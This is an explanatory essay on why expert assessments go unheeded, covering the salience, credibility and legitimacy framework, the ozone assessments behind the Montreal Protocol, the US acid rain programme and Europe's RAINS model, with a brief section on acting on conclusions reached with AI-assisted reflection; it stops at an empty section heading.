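# Why expert findings go unheeded, and how conclusions reached with AI could be acted on

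## What it means for a finding to be heeded

Governments regularly ask experts to review a problem and report on possible responses. *Scientific assessments to facilitate deliberative policy learning* (Kowarsch, Garard and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 130 global reviews were begun over four decades in environmental policy alone, most of them at the request of governmental bodies. Some expert reviews have changed laws and industries within a few years, while others have had no visible effect, and scholars of science advice have long tried to explain the difference. Some writers now propose that people use AI systems to think through what humanity should aim for over the long run. The same question applies to that work, which would achieve little if nobody acted on its conclusions.

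### Assessments and the steps of uptake

An assessment is an organised review in which experts set out the state of knowledge on a question for decision-makers. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, add two conditions. The effort must be formal enough that an outsider can identify the participants, the products and the issuing body. The results must be public, which rules out confidential technical advice. An assessment may include new research, but many only gather and weigh existing studies.

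Uptake is how far decision-makers take a finding, from considering it, to adopting it as a decision, to carrying it out. Suppose the owners of flats in an old building pay a surveyor to inspect the roof, and the surveyor concludes that it will fail within five years. If the owners discuss the report at their annual meeting, they have considered the finding. If they vote to replace the roof, they have adopted it. They have carried it out only when the new roof is on, and a dispute over the bill could still delay that after the vote.

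These steps are coarse. Dunlop (2014) argues in *The Possible Experts* that using knowledge is better understood as a varied process than as an endpoint, and Clark and his co-authors came to a similar view during their research. They began by looking for governments that had adopted different policies than they would have otherwise. They then widened the search to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what the participants believe and what is on the agenda, because such changes can take years to show up in policy. The wider notion probably describes policy change more accurately, but it is much harder to check than consideration, adoption and execution, which leave records.

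The records do not show whether the owners replaced the roof because of the assessment. Perhaps water was already coming through the top-floor ceiling, and they would have replaced the roof without any report. Nor does full uptake mean that the advice was good. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies that advises the European Commission, argues in *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019) that there is no objective test of whether science advice has succeeded. Researchers can measure how satisfied the participants were and which policies changed, but people will still disagree about whether the change was a success.

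### The simple picture

Many scientists and officials hold a view that scholars call the linear model. Public Radio East's *Are Scientists Naive About Politics* (2013) quotes a definition by Pielke, a professor of environmental studies at the University of Colorado, in which agreement on the science has to come first and leads to political consensus, and then to policy action. On this view, the remedy for inaction is more research or clearer explanation of existing research.

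The linear model works well enough for the leaking roof, because everybody in the building wants to stay dry and the only open question is technical. The model also fits an idealised decision-maker, the "rational actor", who has settled goals, welcomes new information and compares the advantages and drawbacks of every option. Clark and colleagues contrast this ideal with a large body of research on how officials actually behave. Officials are short of time and often take the first option that seems good enough. Policy tends to change when a problem and an available solution happen to coincide, and an assessment is only one of the influences at that moment.

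A deeper objection is that facts alone cannot establish that something is a problem, because recognising a problem requires some view of what the world ought to look like. Sarewitz (2004) makes this point in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*. He observes that governments paid for large bodies of research to settle disputes over climate change, nuclear waste, forestry and several other fields, and that the disputes often grew. Nature is so complicated, he argues, that different disciplines will produce different sets of true statements even when each works properly, and each side of a dispute can find a set that suits it.

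Sarewitz illustrates this with the 2000 United States presidential election, which came down to the vote in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots for showing either no vote or too many. A later unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots one accepted as valid. More counting could not settle which ballots to accept. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. The comparison can mislead, because a near-tie makes the counting rule decisive and many scientific findings are nowhere near a tie. But it does show how a question that sounds factual can depend on a choice of criteria.

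In a popular version of the linear model, which researchers call the "deficit model", people resist policy because they lack scientific knowledge. In a study for the British Academy, *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce (2023) report that fewer scientists now believe this. From a review of published research, three British case studies and public workshops, they find that using science does not by itself make people trust a policy more. People trust institutions and leaders they see as competent, honest and fair.

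### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A popular alternative to the linear model came out of the Global Environmental Assessment Project, a research programme based at Harvard University. According to *Designing effective assessments* (Eckley, 2001), a workshop report for the European Environment Agency, the project's researchers had studied more than a dozen assessment processes and could not find one definition of an effective assessment. Failures were easier to recognise, so they worked backwards from those and sorted the reasons for failure into three groups.

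The researchers named the groups salience, credibility and legitimacy. A finding has salience if the people who decide think it bears on a choice they face now. It has credibility with an audience if they believe it is true and competently reached. It has legitimacy with an audience if they think the process behind it was fair to their interests and values, and so think it deserves a hearing.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) adds people to an imaginary case to show why salience, credibility and legitimacy are all needed. With one scientist and one official, the main danger is that the scientist answers a question the official does not have. When a second scientist makes a conflicting recommendation, the official must also decide whom to believe. When several officials with different interests must act on the same advice, each will ask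 whether the process favoured someone else.

Real assessments have failed in these ways. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. An accurate forecast of total rainfall may not help a farmer deciding when to plant, who needs to know when the rains will start. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that too few scientists from such countries were taking part.

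Credibility is the attribute scientists know best, but outsiders judge it differently. Few ministers can check an atmospheric model. Cash and colleagues explain that outsiders instead consider whether well-known experts took part, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether the procedure kept interested parties away from the results. A forecaster can also earn credibility over time, as users compare the forecasts with events.

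Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that audiences make, so the same assessment can do well with one audience and badly with another. Eckley gives the example of the European Environment Agency's 1999 review of Europe's environment. The agency planned the review closely with the European Commission, which made it salient to the Commission. It worked less with the member states, which affected how they received the report in ways the agency had not foreseen.

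Steps that raise one attribute can lower another. At one extreme, the organisers protect a review's credibility by keeping scientists away from policymakers until it is finished and other scientists have checked it, but the scientists may drift towards questions that no official is asking. At the other, governments negotiate the whole text. This may add legitimacy, because each government can see that the process took account of its interests, but scientists may come to regard the result as a political document. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2014) identified four major potential trade-offs among the attributes in bodies that link biodiversity research to policy.

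The conflict does not always arise. Bringing users in early can raise both salience and legitimacy, and local knowledge may also improve the findings. The order of work matters too. Organisers of the United States' national assessment of climate change first asked regional groups what it should cover and left the more selective expert analysis until later. Eckley reports that a seat at the meeting or an authorship credit was sometimes enough for legitimacy, even where the person contributed little of substance, but that salience required real involvement. An organiser might therefore settle for token participation, and would then have a process that people accept but do not use.

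### How much the framework explains

Clark and his co-authors concluded that an assessment needs some minimum level of each of the three attributes to have influence, and that even this does not guarantee it. They presented this conclusion cautiously, because they had chosen their cases to develop propositions and left the testing to others.

Testing has proved difficult. Heink and colleagues objected in 2015 that the three terms are vague and hard to measure, and later use of the terms supports this objection. Cash and his co-authors defined credibility as something an audience perceives. Belcher and others, in a 2016 framework for judging research, defined it as the robustness of the findings and the dependability of the sources, properties research can have even if nobody believes it. In 2018 Hansson and Polk applied the terms to five collaborative research projects, partly to describe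 relations among the participants, and found the terms inadequate for evaluating the effect of research on society.

In *A response to Hansson and Polk (2018)*, Belcher, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) replied that the study had mostly examined how participants felt about working together, whereas the framework concerns how users perceive the knowledge that a project produces. They defended the three terms as a heuristic for understanding what different users expect and for designing research that people will use. This only partly answers the more general complaint. A heuristic can be useful without precise measurement, but it then cannot show that low legitimacy, for example, caused a particular failure.

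Another criticism is that the framework reflects the concerns of scientists. For *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, Dunn and Laing (2017) interviewed more than seventy policymakers about their experience in urban water management and proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Applicability and timing already fall under salience as Cash and his co-authors describe it, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Still, the interviews suggest that officials' daily obstacles are more practical than a scholar might expect. Cash later revisited the framework with Belloy in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge* (2020), and they tentatively judged it still useful in a period of digital change and "post-truth" politics.

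The three terms can also be used circularly, as when an observer learns that a government ignored a report and infers from this alone that the report must have lacked salience. The terms explain an outcome only where there is separate evidence of what the audience thought, preferably from before the decision.

### Other reasons why nobody acts

Even with good evidence about audiences, several other explanations may fit a case equally well.

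Acting on a finding usually means that somebody loses money or power, and those who would lose may be strong enough to block it. Their opposition is easy to mistake for a lack of credibility in the finding, because opponents of a policy often play up the uncertainty in the science, as Cash and his co-authors note. Public doubt may then result from the opposition rather than cause it. It helps to check whether the same critics accept equally uncertain evidence when they have nothing to lose.

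Some disputes about facts are really disagreements about values, which a better assessment will not resolve. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes science as a stand-in for arguments about capitalism, risk and the role of experts in a democracy. Kaebnick similarly observes in *Civic Learning When the Facts Are Politicized* that the climate change dispute depends heavily on values, yet people mostly argue about the facts. One sign is that people's standards of proof shift with the policy at stake. According to Sarewitz, American conservatives were more inclined than liberals to call the science sufficient for building a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while liberals were more inclined to call it sufficient for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

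A finding that nobody opposes can still go unheeded because it comes at the wrong time. The surveyor's report may reach the owners a month after they have spent the year's budget on a lift. They might act on the same report two years later, after a storm. Timing is part of salience, but it is worth considering separately because it may have nothing to do with the quality or design of the assessment.

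Sometimes everyone accepts a finding but nobody has the job of acting on it. If a building's leases don't say who maintains the roof, each owner can agree with the surveyor that it needs repair and still wait for the others to fix it. This is especially likely when a problem crosses borders or ministries. Investigators can check for it by looking at whether any particular body had the authority, the money and a deadline to act.

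Finally, a government can be right to ignore a finding, because the experts are wrong, because they answered too narrow a question, or because it has good reasons to put something else first. SAPEA stresses that scientific advice is usually one input among many and that policymakers often need knowledge that does not yet exist in reliable form. A fair judgement of a decision not to act on a report depends on what decision-makers could have known at the time, including how weak the evidence was. Writers on science advice can overlook this and treat every unheeded report as a failure of politics.

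### AI-assisted reflection

AI-assisted reflection means people using AI systems to find and test arguments and reach considered conclusions about aims and values. A group might ask, for example, how much people alive today should give up to protect those who will live two centuries from now. An AI system could supply arguments the group had missed, point out conflicts between the group's principles, and work out what each answer would imply in cases nobody had considered, but the people would still have to reach the conclusion. The focus here is mainly on long-term priorities, meaning choices about what a society should aim for or protect over decades or longer. A related idea is the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps.

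Conclusions of this kind concern aims as well as facts, which could make them harder to get acted on than an ordinary assessment. No later event will show that a group weighed future people correctly in the way that the next heavy rain will show whether the surveyor was right about the roof, so the group's members cannot build up a record of successful predictions. Legitimacy is also likely to be harder to establish. Kowarsch and colleagues argue that long-term policy questions rest on contestable value assumptions, which raise doubts about legitimacy, particularly where power is unequal. Those who dislike a conclusion that people reached with AI could also ask who chose the system, who framed the questions and whose values shaped the answers. Salience suffers because few officials face a decision this year about the next two centuries. One advantage is that a process openly about aims has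 less reason to present a dispute over values as a dispute over facts. Sarewitz argues that people must bring value disputes into the open and settle them politically before science can help.

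## The ozone layer: assessments that shaped a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, including wavelengths that cause skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the industrial chemicals that destroy this ozone. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Few expert findings have been acted on so fully. Yet governments had received reports on the danger for more than ten years before 1987, and had mostly disagreed about what to do. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson tries to explain what changed.

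### A decade of rival reports

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because the gases are stable and hardly toxic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break down such stable gases, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), which then reacts with an oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

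Some governments acted quickly on the part of the problem that was cheapest to fix. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community capped its production capacity and asked for a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans. CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents remained almost unregulated and kept growing.

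The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions stayed roughly constant. Its estimates were about 7 per cent in 1976, about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The academy had good reasons for each revision, because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and finding new reactions. But to an official deciding whether to restrict an industry, the changing estimates looked like a reason to wait. British government advisers reviewed much the same evidence in 1979 and put far more weight on the uncertainties. Governments could then cite the American report to support controls or the British one to oppose them.

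Governments also had reasons to distrust each other's experts. Clark and colleagues write that many scholars of international relations think officials discount foreign scientific information because they suspect other governments of using it to gain an advantage. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected American firms had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty so they could sell them.

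By 1985 the negotiations had stalled. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, and the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, so each side was asking the other to adopt the policy it already had at home. In March they signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate and do research but did not restrict any chemical.

### The joint assessment of 1985 and 1986

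While diplomats were finishing the convention, Robert Watson, who managed upper-atmosphere research at NASA, was organising an international scientific review. Its sponsors included NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed, and WMO published the result in three volumes in 1986.

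The report contained few surprises for specialists. Atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. If emissions continued at the 1980 rate, average ozone would fall by about 9 per cent in the second half of the twenty-first century, and if emissions grew, the loss would be much larger. The estimate had changed again since 1984, which counts against the idea that governments were simply waiting for a stable estimate.

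Parson attributes the report's influence to how the organisers produced it. They recruited so many of the leading researchers that an opponent would have struggled to find respected outsiders to write a competing report. Because European and American bodies both sponsored it, neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. Of the three audience judgements, the broad recruitment helped credibility and the joint sponsorship helped legitimacy. The authors also had to agree on what the evidence implied for the main questions before governments. Negotiators could still argue over how far to cut CFCs, but it became hard to maintain that unlimited growth was safe.

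A later review, the National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, treats the ozone assessments as a successful model. According to the review, the scientific discussion has to be good enough that busy researchers want to take part, and their participation makes the report a standard reference. Organisers also need short, clear summaries that the authors have approved. The model suits questions about how the atmosphere works, because scientists already agree on how to settle them. Assessments of how environmental change affects people have been much less successful, according to the National Academies, partly because they involve weighing one group's losses against another's.

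In September 1986 the main American industry lobby on CFCs, followed by DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the need for an international limit on growth. This is consistent with Parson's account, but the firms also had another motive. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide on new rules. American producers had good reason to prefer a treaty, which would also bind their foreign competitors, over a law that bound only them.

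### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every southern spring, which no model had predicted. By 1984 the October level was about 40 per cent lower than in the mid-1970s.

It is unclear how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. During the negotiations, scientists did not know whether chlorine, unusual winds or solar activity had caused it, and Benedick reports that the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions. Firm evidence that chlorine was responsible came from research flights out of southern Chile in August and September 1987, which found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. NASA announced the results about two weeks after the treaty was signed. But ministers and voters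 had already seen satellite pictures of the hole, and these probably had some effect.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required industrial countries to cut it by 20 per cent and then, by the late 1990s, by half. It also froze consumption of three halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

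The treaty's 50 per cent cut was a compromise. The United States had first asked for eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. Governments had accepted from the assessment that growth in CFC emissions was dangerous, but nothing in it supported 50 per cent in particular, and scientists soon showed that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising under cuts of that size.

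### From half to zero

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies, published its main findings. The panel had rechecked the records of ground stations and satellites, correcting for instruments whose readings had drifted. It found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 over a band of northern latitudes that includes most of Europe and the United States. The winter losses were larger than models had predicted. The panel also concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

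DuPont's response is the clearest sign here of a finding changing a decision. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. The panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had said since the 1970s that it would do so if credible evidence showed harm. It also stood to profit, because the treaty was about to shrink the CFC market and DuPont was well placed to sell more expensive replacements. The treaty may have made leaving the market attractive, and the panel's report may have determined the timing.

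In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production of CFCs and most halons by 2000 and added two widely used solvents to the list. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of switching away from these chemicals. China and India had stayed out of the treaty until then and joined within about two years. In 1992, after another round of assessments, the parties moved the deadlines for industrial countries forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons.

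### Engineers on the technology panels

To go from halving use of the chemicals to ending it, governments needed to know which uses industry could give up, and when. The parties asked a technology panel to find out in time for the London meeting. The panel later merged with a panel of economists to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

The panel works through committees, each covering one field such as refrigeration, foams or fire protection. Most of the early members were engineers from firms that used the chemicals. Each committee divided its field into applications, compared the alternatives that members had tried in their own plants, and estimated when each application could switch. The remaining applications became candidates for a longer deadline or an exemption. In 1989 the panel concluded that it was technically feasible for the world to cut the five CFCs by at least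 95 per cent by 2000.

Sometimes the engineers found that nobody needed a substitute. Electronics firms used large amounts of one CFC to wash circuit boards after soldering, but some learned to solder in a way that left nothing to wash off. Firefighting equipment released much of its halon during tests and training rather than at fires. Users could stop those releases and save the existing stock for places where nothing else would work.

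According to Parson, companies helped to plan the end of products they relied on because their engineers gained from taking part. The engineers learned what other firms had tried, and companies with an alternative to sell met possible customers. Restrictions were coming anyway, so a firm had little to gain by keeping its engineers at home. An engineer who called a switch impossible might also be sitting next to someone who had already made it. The arrangement still had risks. The National Academies note that technology assessments have to deal with trade secrets and may give some participants an advantage over competitors.

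The panels have also reported when a chemical has no good alternative. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because they lack a good replacement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### Reviews with a decision at the end

The 1987 treaty required the parties to reassess its controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment, so the panels' reports would arrive when governments were already due to discuss whether to change the limits.

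The treaty also made its limits fairly easy to change. The parties can tighten controls on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. They try to reach consensus first, but a qualified majority can decide if that fails. In many other treaties, a country's parliament can keep it out of a stricter rule by refusing to ratify it. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which countries must ratify.

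This probably also made the first agreement easier to reach. Governments that wanted deep cuts could accept 50 per cent in 1987 because they would soon have another chance to seek more, and doubtful governments knew that the parties would review the evidence again before the next decision. The parties have since used the same process for problems the original negotiators did not have in mind. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016 they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring of ozone with supporting these successive changes.

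The assessments still follow a fixed timetable. For the 2026 scientific assessment, NOAA lists second drafts in January, outside review in April, a panel meeting in Geneva in July and delivery of the full report by 31 December.

### Was it an easy problem?

Sceptics reply that ozone was an easy problem and that almost any form of advice would have worked. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The National Academies also point out that replacing a coolant or changing how factories make foam affected the industries concerned but had little effect on the public, whereas switching to nuclear power to limit climate change would affect nearly everyone.

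The gains were also far larger than the costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits would have been more than $1 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, which gave its government a strong reason to act.

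The timing weakens this objection. There were also few producers in 1977, and skin cancer was already part of the debate, yet the governments remained deadlocked until 1986. Substitutes weren't readily available either. DuPont had largely stopped its research on them in the early 1980s, because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal and cheap. Firms developed many of the alternatives after they came to expect controls. The EPA's figures also depended on the scientists' projections of ozone loss, so the assessments were part of the reason the decision looked easy.

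Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a partial test of how the process works when users have more to lose. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and it went through the same kind of panels and reviews, but progress was slower. Strawberry and tomato growers, among others, argued that the alternatives did not work as well on their farms, and the United States obtained exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline for industrial countries.

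The features that made the ozone problem easier to solve probably explain why the treaty could go so far once governments agreed to act. The joint assessment helps explain why they agreed when they did, but a single case isn't enough to separate its effect from those of the lawsuit, the growth in CFC sales and the Antarctic hole, which all came within a few years of each other. The technology panels are more likely to have made a difference of their own, because they helped find the substitutes that later made the problem look easy.

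### Recovery and what the treaty missed

The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 over the rest of the world. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page lists the full report for the end of the year.

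The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

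The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the material would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's newer figures, which put the escape rate at about 3.6 per cent and the growth in feedstock use at 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, this would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, so the study must be measuring recovery differently from the WMO projection of 2040. The length of the delay is therefore more informative than the final date.

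The parties have been slower to act on such gaps than they were in 1990. In November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks. A year later they discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured level in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. They asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They also agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

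## Acid rain: one problem, two assessments, different influence

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mainly from coal-fired power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. The acids can come down hundreds of miles away, where they make lakes too acidic for fish and wash nutrients out of the soil. By the late 1970s, people in the northeastern United States blamed power stations in the Midwest for their dying lakes, and Scandinavians blamed Britain and central Europe. Controls would therefore cost one region money and mostly benefit another. The US Congress and Europe's treaty negotiators both turned to scientists, so two assessments of the same problem can be compared.

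### The American research programme

Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend a response. About a dozen federal agencies took part. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, shows that yearly research funding rose from $17 million in 1982 to $86 million in 1987. *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (Schindler, 1992) puts the program's total cost at about $570 million.

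The money paid for some good science. Researchers sampled lakes by helicopter and built a detailed model of how pollution moves through the air. They also used fossils of tiny algae in the mud at the bottom of individual lakes to work out how acidic the water was when each layer settled. Most of the sensitive lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains had acidified during the twentieth century, and the timing fitted acid rain better than changes in land use.

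NAPAP was also supposed to explain what the research meant for policy. It planned assessments for 1985, 1987 and 1989, and one group of staff worked on ways to compare policy options. In September 1985 a new director, Laurence Kulp, took over and began rewriting the first assessment. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, recount that the programme then disbanded the assessment group and spent the money on other research. GAO found that NAPAP had also cut back its legally required work on economic effects, and that its annual reports made no policy recommendations. Officials told GAO that the science was still too uncertain.

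Scientists attacked the summary of the first assessment, published in 1987. It counted few American lakes as damaged because few had a pH below 5, although earlier studies had found harm starting below 6. A lower pH means more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold change. Schindler, a lake ecologist in Canada, had deliberately acidified a lake from pH 6.5 to about 5 and seen it lose roughly a third of its species, yet NAPAP's standard would have counted that lake as undamaged. Schindler was hostile to the programme and may not be an impartial source, but it did back down. Kulp resigned, a NAPAP representative withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing, and the final report accepted the threshold of 6.

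### The law of 1990

While NAPAP was repairing its reputation, the politics changed. The Reagan administration had resisted controls throughout the 1980s, and officials had cited the need for more research as a reason to wait. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who had long sought controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. The new president, George H. W. Bush, also wanted a law. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992), an article hostile to the policy, also credits Bush and environmental groups with pushing the law through.

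The Senate and the House passed their bills in April and May 1990, and Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments in November. NAPAP had circulated drafts of its scientific findings by then, but its integrated assessment, which was meant to weigh the options, came out in 1991. Pielke and Betsill quote a congressional staff member who called it "totally irrelevant" to the law. They think this is an overstatement, because NAPAP had some indirect influence, but they agree that it failed in its main task.

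The programme's own reviewers largely agreed. An oversight board found that NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment. Milton Russell, who chaired the board, wrote in *NAPAP* that the programme had virtually no influence on the legislation. He blamed weak assessment and late, unclear communication, but also politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 amendments as NAPAP's legacy, but the order of events makes this hard to accept.

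NAPAP's work would have been a poor match for policymakers' questions even if it had arrived on time. Janetos, who managed acid rain research at the Environmental Protection Agency, recalls in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that policymakers wanted to know how many lakes and forests were damaged and whether the damage would get worse. The programme had put most of its money into atmospheric science, and little of that science entered the debate over the law. Schindler adds that the expensive air model did not go much beyond what a National Academy of Sciences committee had estimated in 1983. Congress had scientific grounds for acting in 1990, but they came mostly from research that was older and cheaper than NAPAP's.

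### How the RAINS model worked

European governments began with a simple rule. In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, regardless of where their pollution landed. They agreed to this without an integrated model, as Hordijk notes in *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* (1991). Britain, Poland and Spain refused to sign, and any government could also refuse to sign the next treaty.

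Negotiators of that treaty wanted to relate each country's cut in emissions to the damage those emissions did. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had been building a suitable computer model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), since 1983. Scientific organisations from both sides of the Iron Curtain funded IIASA, and researchers from many countries worked on the model, so governments had less reason to suspect that it was built to serve a rival.

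*Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1992) describes the version of RAINS that negotiators used. RAINS first estimates each country's emissions from the fuel it expects to burn, the sulphur in that fuel and the pollution controls on its power stations. It then calculates where the sulphur lands, using Norwegian meteorologists' estimates of how much of each country's sulphur falls on each square of a map. The meteorologists based these estimates on air movements they had traced over Europe in five years.

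Every square also has a critical load, which is the most acid its sensitive ecosystems can take without damage, as far as scientists know. Soil formed from limestone neutralises acid and so has a high critical load, while soil formed from granite has a low one. Finally, RAINS lists the ways each country could cut emissions, ranked by cost per tonne. These include burning low-sulphur fuel and fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust gases.

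A user can run the model in two directions. In one, the user enters a set of national cuts and gets back their cost and the remaining damage. In the other, the user enters limits on the sulphur reaching each square, and the model searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that meets them all. In symbols, it chooses a cut rᵢ for each country i so as to

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(rᵢ), subject to bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ for every square j.

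Cᵢ(rᵢ) is the cost to country i of its cut, and Eᵢ is what the country would emit without it. aᵢⱼ is the share of those emissions that lands on square j, and bⱼ is background sulphur that no country in the model controls. Lⱼ is the square's limit, which may be its critical load or a less strict value.

### A two-country example

The following numbers are invented. Westland and Eastland each emit 100 thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and the only sensitive area is a group of lakes in Eastland. The wind carries 30 per cent of Westland's emissions to the lakes. Eastland's power stations are mostly downwind of the lakes, so only 10 per cent of its emissions reach them. The lakes therefore receive 40 thousand tonnes a year, twice their critical load of 20 thousand.

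Westland can remove its first 60 thousand tonnes for €2 million per thousand tonnes, and any more costs €8 million per thousand. Eastland can remove its first 30 thousand tonnes for €1 million per thousand tonnes, and any more costs €5 million per thousand.

Eastland's first cuts cost less per tonne than Westland's, but most of that sulphur would not have reached the lakes. Keeping a thousand tonnes out of the lakes therefore costs €10 million in Eastland and about €6.7 million in Westland. The cheapest plan makes all of Westland's cheap cuts, which keep 18 thousand tonnes out of the lakes, and cuts 20 thousand tonnes in Eastland to keep out the last 2 thousand.

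| Invented figures, per year | Equal cuts | Cheapest cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Westland's cut (thousand tonnes) | 50 | 60 |
| Eastland's cut (thousand tonnes) | 50 | 20 |
| Sulphur dioxide reaching the lakes (thousand tonnes) | 20 | 20 |
| Westland's cost (€ million) | 100 | 120 |
| Eastland's cost (€ million) | 130 | 20 |
| Total cost (€ million) | 230 | 140 |

The two plans protect the lakes equally well, and the cheaper one saves €90 million a year. But Westland pays €20 million more than it would under equal cuts, and the lakes are in another country. If Westland stopped at 50 while Eastland cut only 20, the lakes would receive 23 thousand tonnes and remain above their critical load. Eastland could pay Westland's extra cost and still save a lot, but the calculation doesn't oblige it to.

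### The model in the negotiations

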